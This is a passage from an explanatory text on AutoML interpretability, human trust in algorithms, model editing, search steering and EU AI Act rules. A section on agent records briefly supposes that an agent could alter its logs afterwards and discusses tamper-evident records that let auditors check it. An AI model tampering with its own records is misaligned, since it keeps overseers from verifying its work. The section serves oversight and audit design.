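### Which settings mattered

The map assumes that a setting matters less the deeper it lies in the tree. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) instead estimates from the scores how much each setting matters. Suppose a search varies the depth of the trees in a model and its learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model, and gets these accuracies:

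| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow trees | 70% | 74% |
| Deep trees | 80% | 92% |

The overall average is 79%. Shallow trees average 72% and deep trees 86%, each 7 points from the overall average, so depth contributes a variance of 7² = 49. The averages for the two learning rates are each 4 points from the overall average, so the learning rate contributes 4² = 16. If these two effects simply added together, shallow trees with a low learning rate would score 79 − 7 − 4 = 68%, which is 2 points below the actual figure. The other combinations are also off by 2 points, so the interaction between depth and learning rate contributes 2² = 4. Of the total variance of 69, depth therefore explains 71%, the learning rate 23% and their interaction 6%.

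In general, the method writes the predicted performance $\hat{y}$ of a configuration $\theta$ as a sum of effects, one for each subset $U$ of the hyperparameters $N$, and measures the importance of each subset by its share of the variance:

$$\hat{y}(\theta)=\sum_{U\subseteq N}\hat{f}_U(\theta_U), \qquad F_U=\frac{\mathbb{V}_U}{\mathbb{V}}.$$

In practice, a search tries only a fraction of the possible combinations of hyperparameter values. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, therefore fit a random forest to the recorded scores and analyse its predictions. They tested this on an algorithm that finds topics in text, for which they knew the results of all 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. Predictions based on 100 of these combinations closely matched the true averages. One hyperparameter, the batch size, explained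 65% of the variation in performance.

They also analysed searches by Auto-WEKA, an AutoML system with 768 hyperparameters. On the five datasets they report in detail, the type of model mattered most, explaining 31% to 58% of the variation. Some of these searches had recorded only about 100 results, very few for estimating the effects of hundreds of minor settings. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) lists the need for a large, representative sample among the method's limitations. Each result also applies only to one search on one dataset, as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) points out.

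A hyperparameter can be important because changing it makes performance worse. On one set of problems for CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, individual hyperparameters explained 55% of the variation in performance but only 5% of the variation in improvements over the default. Most of the variation came from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults. Hutter and colleagues treat every result worse than the default as equal to it before they run the analysis, so that harmful changes don't inflate a hyperparameter's importance.

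### HyperSHAP

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, measure the gain from tuning directly. They use Shapley values, which in the previous section divided a prediction among features, to divide a gain in performance among hyperparameters. This requires a "game", a rule that gives every subset $S$ of the hyperparameters a value. If $\lambda^0$ is the default configuration, $\lambda^*$ the one the search returned and $\text{Val}$ the validation score, three of their games are

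$$\begin{aligned}\text{ablation:}\quad & \nu_A(S)=\text{Val}(\lambda^*\oplus_S\lambda^0)\\ \text{tunability:}\quad & \nu_T(S)=\max_{\lambda}\,\text{Val}(\lambda\oplus_S\lambda^0)\\ \text{optimiser bias:}\quad & \nu_O(S)=\text{Val}(\mathcal{O}(S))-\nu_T(S).\end{aligned}$$

Here $\oplus_S$ means taking the hyperparameters in $S$ from the first configuration and the rest from the default, and $\mathcal{O}(S)$ is what the optimiser finds when it can tune only those in $S$. Ablation shows which changes produced the gain in the returned model. Tunability measures how much each hyperparameter could have contributed, and optimiser bias measures how far the optimiser fell short of the best result.

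Suppose a model has a default accuracy of 80%. Tuning either its learning rate or its momentum, which carries part of each training adjustment over into the next, raises accuracy to 88%, and tuning both brings no further gain. If the search changed only the learning rate, ablation attributes all 8 points of the gain to it. Tunability attributes 4 points to each setting, because tuning either one alone can produce the full gain.

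Wever and colleagues found this pattern in a benchmark for training a language model. In the ablation, most of the gain came from the initial learning rate, but when measured by tunability, momentum was equally important and largely interchangeable with the learning rate. Someone who saw only the ablation result might wrongly conclude that momentum was not worth tuning.

In the same illustration, an optimiser with a bug that stopped it from changing the learning rate could still reach 88% through momentum, so its final score would look normal. The optimiser-bias game would expose the bug, because the optimiser would stay at 80% when allowed to tune only the learning rate. Wever and colleagues tested the game on two deliberately faulty optimisers. One tuned each hyperparameter separately, and the game showed that it missed gains from changing several together. The other could not change weight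 decay, the most important setting on that dataset, and the game showed that its losses came from that setting.

One comparison of tunability with functional ANOVA used each to pick two hyperparameters, then searched over only those two. The searches based on tunability found better models. Functional ANOVA can underrate a hyperparameter that has many possible values. In a made-up example, two hyperparameters each add one point to the score when set correctly, but one has two possible values and the other has ten. The variances they produce in the score are 0.25 and 0.09, although both are equally worth tuning.

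Calculating tunability takes a lot of computation, because every subset of hyperparameters needs a separate search and ten hyperparameters have 1,024 subsets. Wever and colleagues suggest avoiding most of the training by using a statistical model of the scores. To measure optimiser bias, they take the best result from a group of optimisers as the standard, so the game can't be used to detect a weakness that the whole group shares. They have not yet extended the method to complete pipelines, where a setting such as tree depth exists only if the search has chosen a model with trees. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) deals with hyperparameter importance in such search spaces.

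### Why curves drawn from search data can mislead

Partial dependence plots usually show how a model's prediction changes with a feature, but they can also show how predicted performance changes with a hyperparameter. This helps show whether to raise or lower the hyperparameter, which importance scores don't show. In Bayesian optimisation, the performance predictions can come from the statistical model that the software already uses to choose candidates.

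The search collects most of its data in regions that score well. Suppose it makes 180 of its 200 tries in the lower half of the range of learning rates and 20 in the upper half. A plot of the effect of network size averages over both halves with equal weight, so half of the average comes from a region where the statistical model has only 20 results to fit and may be badly wrong.

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, correct for this in two steps. They first add a confidence band to the curve. The statistical model reports a variance $\hat{s}^2$ for each prediction, and they average it over $n$ sampled values of the other hyperparameters:

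$$\hat{s}_S^2(\lambda_S)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{s}^2\big(\lambda_S,\lambda_C^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the value of the hyperparameter in the plot and $\lambda_C^{(i)}$ the $i$-th sample of the others. They then split the search space repeatedly, much as a decision tree does, to separate well-explored regions from poorly explored ones, and draw a curve for each. In the example, a split on the learning rate would give a fairly reliable curve for the lower half and a very uncertain one for the upper half.

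They tested this on 35 datasets, with 200 tries per search for a neural network with seven hyperparameters. After six splits, the bands in the region around the best configuration were 30% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the hyperparameter, and the curves were closer to the truth.

In one search on a dataset called shuttle, larger networks appeared to make more errors in the uncorrected plot, when they actually made fewer. A user who trusted the plot would have limited the next search to small networks. The confidence band was wide enough to show that the curve was uncertain, but only the split produced a curve that users could rely on.

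The splitting correction sometimes made the estimates slightly less accurate on an artificial test function, when the search data were most heavily concentrated in good regions. The reliable curve also covers only the neighbourhood of the best configuration, so it can't show whether a better region exists elsewhere. A wide band in another region at least shows the user that the search tried few configurations there.

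### A bug found by looking

Such a display exposed a fault in the XAutoML trial. One participant, an AutoML researcher, loaded results from a system that was supposed to build longer and longer pipelines, then spend the later part of the search on the most promising ones. The replay of the merged graph showed the expected growth during the first half, but towards the end the system suddenly favoured very short pipelines and ignored the longer ones it had already tried. After the session, the researcher checked the code and found a bug that forced the system to choose the shortest possible pipeline.

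The researcher using the display spotted the odd behaviour in under two minutes. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that a careful reading of the log file would also have revealed it, so the display's advantage was speed. The researcher also knew how the search was meant to behave, whereas a physician watching the same replay would have had no reason to find short pipelines suspicious.

The ratings from the trial show a similar divide. Data scientists' rating of how well they understood what happened during the search rose from 2.88 to 4.19, while domain experts' rating rose only from 2.84 to 3.37.

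The data scientists' performance gives some support to their higher ratings, since even those who had never used AutoML could tell fixed, template-based and flexible searches apart. But recognising a type of search is easier than noticing that a search has gone wrong, and the trial did not include a search with a planted fault. Such a test would show whether experts typically notice faults, as the researcher did, or whether that discovery was lucky.

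### What different users want explained

Lindauer and colleagues distinguish four levels of interpretability:

1. The final model, and why it makes its predictions.
2. The learning algorithm, including how its performance develops during training.
3. The AutoML system, including why it chose a pipeline and how hyperparameters affected the result.
4. The comparative performance of AutoML systems across many datasets, and which design choices explain it.

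Functional ANOVA, HyperSHAP and the corrected plots work at the third level, but domain experts mostly care about the first. A physician who asks why the software chose a model may therefore get an answer about hyperparameters that is correct but doesn't help them.

Lindauer and colleagues argue that AutoML research has concentrated on predictive performance and speed and neglected transparency, flexibility and ease of use. They say many systems run once and return a single model, but people often discover what they want only after seeing the first results. A hospital may learn from the first model that it needs fewer missed cases, or that one feature arrives too late to be useful.

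This is a convincing reason to make AutoML more interactive, but it doesn't mean that research on performance has been a mistake, since users in both card sorts put performance first. Lindauer and several of his co-authors also develop methods for explaining searches, so they have an interest in the field paying more attention to those methods.

Paterakis and colleagues want explanations to cover the whole analysis. They offer a bank of 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask, and suggest that an agent based on a language model could answer each group in terms that group understands. Even a fluent answer about the search would need to be checked against the record of what the software did.

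### An audit instead of a view

Alice, the imagined physician, needs someone competent to confirm that the search worked, but she does not need to see what a Bayesian optimiser did on its 150th try. She relies on a laboratory's quality control in the same way, without inspecting its machines. The trial supports this objection to showing everyone the search, since the displays did little to help domain experts understand it.

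An auditor could confirm that the search did not use the test patients' data, compare its result with that of a random search of the same length, and run the software on artificial data where the best pipeline is known. Alice could read the auditor's findings in a minute. A display that she can't interpret might make her overconfident. Similarly, showing people the model's coefficients in the apartment experiments seems to have made them less likely to correct its mistakes.

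But auditors need the displays themselves. A standard checklist might have missed the bug that favoured short pipelines, because the software still returned working models. The researcher noticed the bug by watching the search, without knowing in advance what to look for.

An auditor also needs Alice to answer some questions, such as whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm and whether a measurement will be available when she needs the prediction. She should therefore see what the search was set to maximise and which data it could use, even if she never sees how it moved through the search space. None of these studies compares people who see the displays with people who receive an auditor's report, so the case for audits rests on the trial's indirect evidence and on common sense.

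Both approaches require the software to keep and release a record of the search. When commercial products withhold the search space and the hyperparameters, an outside auditor is no better able than Alice to check the search.

### Records of what an agent did

Agents based on language models make some of these methods harder to use. XAutoML's map needs the range of every hyperparameter, but an agent that writes its own code has no fixed list of hyperparameters.

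Work from 2026 therefore concentrates on records. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum record for agents that do research. The record includes every candidate, how the agent derived it from earlier ones, its scores, the decisions to keep or drop it, and any human intervention. It also links each claim in the agent's final report to its supporting evidence. For model search, this would let an auditor trace a reported accuracy to a particular version of the code and set of patients.

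*Soei* (2026), a study of software agents, found that about one in four sessions in which an agent changed code ended without anyone verifying the change, although a person was there at the end of every session. One question it proposes for audits is whether the evidence that a change works is newer than the change. If an agent measures a model's test score and then changes how the pipeline fills in missing values, the score no longer applies to the current model.

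*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that records everything an agent receives before each call to the language model, every tool it uses, and every file it changes. The agent has no access to the logging software. The system also records which language model the researcher requested and which one the provider reports having used, since the same name may not always refer to the same model. Without this record, an auditor who repeats a search and gets a different result may not know whether the agent is unreliable or the model has changed.

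An agent or its operator could still alter a log afterwards. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes records that reveal tampering and let an auditor replay a run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends protecting logs against tampering and including the plans an agent rejected. In model search, an auditor needs the rejected attempts to judge how inflated the winning score is.

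These works concern agents in general, and most are proposals, so they provide little evidence that better records lead to better models or better decisions about using those models. A tamper-evident log does not prevent a search from training on its test patients, and someone still has to find the mistake in the log. A program could do some of that work by counting the candidates and checking that the final test came after the last change to the code and that no earlier step opened the test data.

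## Experiments on rejecting accurate algorithms and being allowed to change them

The AutoML experiments described earlier changed what people could see about a model but kept its score the same. Psychologists and computer scientists have varied accuracy in simpler tasks, such as predicting exam results or the outcome of a date. These experiments didn't use AutoML, but they had hundreds or thousands of participants, compared with 10 to 36 in the AutoML experiments.

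### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people recruited online to judge 40 speed dates. For each date, participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some saw no accuracy figure for the model. Others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. The researchers had built four models, so each figure was true. All four models made the same predictions for these 40 dates, so only the stated accuracy differed between groups.

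People followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than if it was lower or missing. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Halfway through, everyone learned their own accuracy and the model's on the first 20 dates. The model's was always 80%. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

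Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. After people saw the model get only 55% right, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and one of 90% no longer had a detectable effect, though the wider gap between 50% and 90% still did. Observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model, whatever its stated accuracy.

Much of this is sensible. A model with 70% accuracy has about a 24% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 cases right, and one with 90% accuracy has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right. A result of 16 out of 20 is therefore consistent with either accuracy, so people have reason to keep using the stated figure. But a model with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20 cases. A hospital that sees such a result on its own patients should stop relying on the vendor's figure.

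Trust rose after the feedback in all ten groups, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had matched the model's accuracy. Yin and colleagues infer that people mostly compared the model's accuracy with their own rather than with the advertised figure. They suggest asking people to make some predictions before they use a model, so that they know how accurate they are without it.

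### Choosing the worse forecaster

In other experiments, seeing a model's results made people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to forecast how successful business students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. Participants and a statistical model used the same information, such as test scores and work experience. Before the paid part, some people watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

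People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it over their own. This also held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in a different task, where participants ranked US states by airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

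In the first study, people who had seen neither set of forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen both rated it at 2.63. Confidence in their own forecasts was about the same in the two groups (2.70 and 2.66), even though those forecasts had larger errors than the model's.

However, the model was not very accurate. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and the participants' by about 27. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, guessing 50 every time would give an average error of 25. Participants therefore had good reason to think the model was poor, though not that their own predictions were better.

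### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could revise the estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, since the algorithm simply averaged many people's estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

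$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when it was labelled as other people's. When guessing a man's weight, they moved on average 0.45 of the way from their first guess towards the algorithm's advice, compared with 0.30 for the same advice labelled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and settled on 152 would have moved 0.45 of the way. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

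The two sets of findings are mostly consistent. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes did not avoid it either. People's choices also depend on whose estimate they would use instead. In the airline task, without any feedback, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

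Expertise also reduced the preference for algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison used only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

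It is harder to explain why feedback raised trust in the speed-dating experiment but lowered it in the student forecasts. One likely reason is that the feedback took different forms. Participants in the speed-dating experiment saw a summary comparing the model's 80% accuracy with their own lower accuracy. The forecasters saw the model make errors on one student after another, since a percentile forecast is almost never exactly right. They also had to accept the model for all ten students or for none.

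AutoML users often resemble the people who avoided the model, because the software typically shows how many cases the model gets wrong, their alternative may be a model they built by hand, and many of them are experts. A novice who sees one high score and has no model of their own is more like the people who welcomed algorithmic advice.

### A right to adjust the forecast

If people avoid an algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong, letting them correct it might make them accept it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies. Participants forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. They could use a model built from thousands of students' records, and they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

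In the first study, 288 people made 20 forecasts each. One group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Two other groups had the same choice but could alter the model's forecasts within limits. The second study, with 816 people online, tested progressively tighter limits.

| Study | Change permitted | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
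| First | None | 32% | – |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Second | None | 47% | – |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Cutting the limit on changes from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. A change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so most of these people can't have wanted control in order to fix the model's large mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily much. They didn't test limits below 2, and people would presumably see the offer as a trick if the limit were small enough.

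People who could make changes ended up with smaller errors and larger bonuses, but because more of them used the model, not because their changes were good. The third study makes this clearer. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and then picked a method for ten more. In the second round, average errors were:

- 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10
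- 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged
- 20.3 for people who saw the model's forecasts and could depart from them freely
- 24.5 for people who relied on their own forecasts.

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but in a randomised comparison, participants whose options included limited adjustment also did better than those whose options included free adjustment. Even after learning how large their errors had been, over 80% of people in every group still used the model in some way.

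People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further study, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose a statistical model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

For AutoML, the important gap is that Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that were better than the people using them. If being allowed to make a small change draws people just as strongly to a bad model, it makes them more willing to deploy a model without giving them any more reason to trust it.

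### Replications and meta-analyses

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the adjustment experiment on two online platforms in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. They report difficulty reproducing the original results, which they confirmed only in part. The effect is therefore less certain than the large differences in the table suggest.

They also tested what they call process control, which lets people influence how a model is trained rather than change its predictions. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its input factors did not. Combining control over training with control over predictions worked no better than either alone. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what AutoML users ask for, and it suggests that adding more controls to a tool won't by itself make people more willing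 to use it.

Several meta-analyses have examined whether people dislike algorithms in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI among consumers (an average standardised difference of −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person offered the human version would respond more favourably than one offered the AI version about 56% of the time. Reactions varied systematically with the domain and the label used for the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues think some of the resistance is an artefact of how researchers study it.

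In a meta-analysis of 163 studies, described by MIT Sloan, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people tended to prefer AI when they considered it more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) used 287 results from over 119,000 people and likewise found that acceptance depended on the AI's capability and role. These findings are evidence against the idea that people simply distrust machines, but they are averages over very different situations, so they can't be used to predict whether a cardiologist will accept a particular model.

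### Three things called modification

In the adjustment experiments, people changed individual forecasts, not the model itself. AutoML users who ask to modify a model usually mean a different kind of change, such as editing the finished model or steering the search towards another one. These three kinds of change affect different numbers of cases and need different tests.

| Kind of change | Example | Cases affected | What needs testing |
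|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a prediction | A physician raises one patient's risk from 20% to 30% | One | The physician's final decisions as well as the model |
| Editing the model | A physician redraws the curve for age | Every later patient | The edited model, on unused cases |
| Steering the search | A hospital tells the software that missed cases are worse than false alarms | Every later patient, through a different winner | The new winner, on cases that influenced neither the search nor the hospital's instructions |

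The best evidence that control increases acceptance concerns the first kind of control, which AutoML users rarely mention. Editing a pipeline takes far more work than moving a forecast by 2 percentiles, and it may break something, so the 76% is not evidence that editable pipelines make people trust AutoML.

### Editing a curve

Additive models, such as the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, are the easiest to edit because each feature has its own curve or step. The model adds these together to get the logarithm of the odds of death. Suppose a patient without asthma has a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, and the asthma term is −0.5. If the same patient had asthma, the model would multiply the odds by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, giving a risk of 6.3%. A physician who knows that the lower risk only reflects intensive treatment can set the term to 0, which returns the risk to 10%,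 or to +0.3, which raises it to 13%. The edit changes the predictions for all patients with asthma and no one else.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model can hide the problem. If the data also record inhaler prescriptions, the new model can use them to identify the same patients and again give them a low risk. Editing the finished model instead leaves the other curves unchanged, but part of the pattern may already be in the inhaler curve, so the physician has to check related features too.

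In 2022 a team that included Caruana released GAM Changer, a tool that lets users drag, flatten or smooth such curves and immediately see how the edits change the model's performance and its predictions for the affected patients. Physicians used it to examine and correct models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. Seven data scientists who tried it found it easy to use and suited to their work. These findings are evidence that the tool is useful, but they don't show that people's edits improve care.

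The same tool would have let Alice, the imagined physician, remove the effect of sex because she disagreed with it. Suppose that among otherwise similar patients, the true risk is 20% for men and 10% for women, with equal numbers of each. A model that ignores sex predicts a 15% risk for everyone. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 18%, they would treat nobody using this model, but would treat the men using the unedited one. Alice would be making the same kind of edit as the physician who corrects the asthma term, and just as confidently. Telling the good edit from the bad one requires outside medical knowledge.

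Pipelines with more complicated models are harder to edit in this way, because changing one setting can alter every prediction. Most of the code edits in the AutoDS experiment did not improve the score.

### Steering the search

Users can steer a search by changing its space, its goal or its starting assumptions. Lindauer and colleagues note that practitioners gave customisability some of their lowest ratings for current tools, and that users want to adapt the search space using what they learned from earlier runs. The simplest option is to restrict the space, for instance to readable models.

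Changing the goal can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model misses 10 sick patients and raises 10 false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 25. The first makes 20 errors and the second 30, so a search for the most accurate model selects the first. If the hospital considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 60 and 50, and the search selects the second. A physician can thus contribute a judgment that the data don't contain, such as how bad a missed case is, without changing any model.

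A user's beliefs about good settings can also guide Bayesian optimisation. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the software calculates how much it expects to gain from trying each candidate $\lambda$, written $\alpha(\lambda)$, and tries the one with the highest value. In 2022 Carl Hvarfner and colleagues proposed πBO, which multiplies this by the user's belief $\pi(\lambda)$ that the best settings lie there:

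$$\alpha_\pi(\lambda) = \alpha(\lambda)\,\pi(\lambda)^{\beta/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of the current try, and $\beta$ controls how long the user's belief influences the choice. Suppose a user gives a learning rate of 0.01 a weight of 0.8 and a rate of 0.3 a weight of 0.2. The software calculates an expected gain of 0.4 points for the first and 0.6 for the second. With $\beta = 10$, the values at the tenth try are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the software picks 0.01, the rate the user favors. At the hundredth try the exponent is 0.1 and the values are about 0.39 and 0.51, so the software picks 0.3 instead.

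On one deep-learning task, πBO reached the required accuracy 12.5 times as fast as well-known forms of Bayesian optimisation. Hvarfner and colleagues also proved that, for a common choice of $\alpha$, a wrong belief does not change the rate at which the search eventually converges. A small project may stop too early to benefit from this. If the expected gains in the example stayed the same, the software would choose 0.01 over the user's disfavoured setting through the 34th try, so a search of 30 tries would never test that setting.

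A bad belief about settings mostly wastes time, because the software still scores every candidate in the same way. A bad goal is more dangerous, because the search will find a candidate that meets it and report a good score. A designer who wants to give novices some control could therefore start with beliefs about settings, but novices are the least likely to have any. Physicians know about costs and features, but their mistakes matter most in those controls.

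### When human changes improve predictions

A person's forecast can improve on a more accurate model only if the two make sufficiently different mistakes. Let $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ be the typical sizes of the model's and the person's errors and $\rho$ the correlation between them. If neither is biased, giving the person a small weight reduces the overall error only when

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_h}.$$

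In the third adjustment study, the errors were about 18.2 and 24.5, a ratio of 0.74. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, and anything those facts leave out affects both forecasts, so the errors are probably highly correlated. Unsurprisingly, the participants' adjustments did little to improve the forecasts.

A physician who can see that a patient is grey and breathless has information that may be missing from the records. This lowers the correlation and can make large adjustments worthwhile. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters with important extra information may do better without tight limits. A limit of 2 percentage points would reduce the harm a careless user could do, but it would also stop a physician from making a large correction in an obvious emergency. One compromise is to allow large changes but require a reason, such as a fact the model did not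 have.

Being able to change a model can itself raise trust in it. In the third study, everyone worked with the same model, but people who had been able to change its forecasts in the first round were more confident in it relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, against 12% of those who had not been able to change it. This may be partly because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts made none of their own in the first round, and so never learned how large their own errors were. The extra confidence helped because the model was accurate. It would do harm if someone edited a flawed pipeline, felt it was now theirs and stopped checking it. The AutoDS experiment suggests that this is a realistic worry, since people who coded by hand were more confident in their models even though those models scored slightly worse.

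### Testing again after a change

Once a model is edited, its old score no longer applies. Scoring it again on the same test patients is fair only if nobody uses the result to decide which edits to keep. Suppose a physician tries ten edits to the heart disease model. Each changes the prediction for 6 of the 61 test patients, and none helps or harms accuracy on average. Each changed prediction turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so an edit's effect on the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}/61$, or 4 percentage points. If the edits affect different patients more or less at random, the best of the ten will appear to improve accuracy by about 6 points.

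Nested resampling solves this problem for software, but it is hard to apply to people. The physician would have to repeat the editing five times, each time without knowing about the patients in the held-out group, but would remember patients seen in earlier rounds. It is more practical to set aside a second test set, finish all the editing and score the result once. With 303 patients, that leaves even fewer for the search, so a small clinic may have to collect new cases.

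Testing on new cases may not show whether an edit like the asthma correction is sound, because the edit would probably lower the score on those cases too. A rule that accepts only edits that raise the score would reject it. The physician can instead check that predictions for patients without asthma are unchanged and record the medical reason for the edit, so that a colleague can challenge it.

When physicians can adjust single predictions, the hospital needs a separate record of their decisions, because the test score measures only the model. If the hospital stores each prediction, the physician's adjusted figure and the eventual outcome, it can compare the model's errors with those of the adjusted figures after a few hundred cases. It may find that adjustments reduce errors for one group of patients and increase them for another, and it can then permit them where they help.

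## What rules in medicine and finance require beyond a good score

Laws and regulators limit hospitals' and banks' freedom to decide who may change a model and what evidence they need before using one. These rules are good evidence of what institutions want besides a high score, but weaker evidence of what makes a model reliable, because regulators also want someone to answer for its mistakes. Some of the AutoML users in the interviews worried about that accountability.

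### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright and sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An organisation that uses a system is a deployer and has lighter duties. A bank that builds a credit model with AutoML and uses it on its own applicants is both provider and deployer.

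Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum, so a bank whose model has an AUC of 0.80 has to argue that this is enough for lending.

The AI Act defines validation data as data for tuning the settings that training does not learn, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the updated text). A provider therefore can't present the validation score used to choose a model in an AutoML search as the independent evaluation. Article 10 adds that the data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. This helps prevent the failures that hospitals had with models developed elsewhere, but the Act doesn't expressly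 require a test at another hospital.

Article 11 requires technical documentation describing how the provider built the system, what the system was designed to optimise, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This comes close to requiring evidence that the search was sound. However, the required contents don't include rejected candidates, so a provider could describe the winning pipeline in detail without disclosing that it was the best of 200.

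Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't require a readable model or any specific method of explanation.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A button for rejecting predictions meets only part of this requirement. The clinicians who saw heatmaps from biased models could reject the predictions but still did worse than they had without help.

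### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

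It left the articles on accuracy, transparency and human oversight as they were, but changed some of the surrounding duties. Small companies could already use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and somewhat larger ones now can too. A hospital that has bought a system may now process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to check it for bias, but only under strict conditions and if other data won't do.

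The European Commission may still reduce the AI Act's duties for medical AI. By August 2027 it has to specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit the Act's duties there.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Authorities can now fine providers who break this rule, which could help people who use commercial AutoML. A bank that builds its credit model with a commercial AutoML service would therefore have a strong reason to demand the search space and hyperparameters that such services often withhold. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, but their users can usually inspect the search anyway.

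If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the bank significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares banks from redoing old work, but it also gives a bank with a mediocre model a reason not to redesign it.

### Explanations for the people affected

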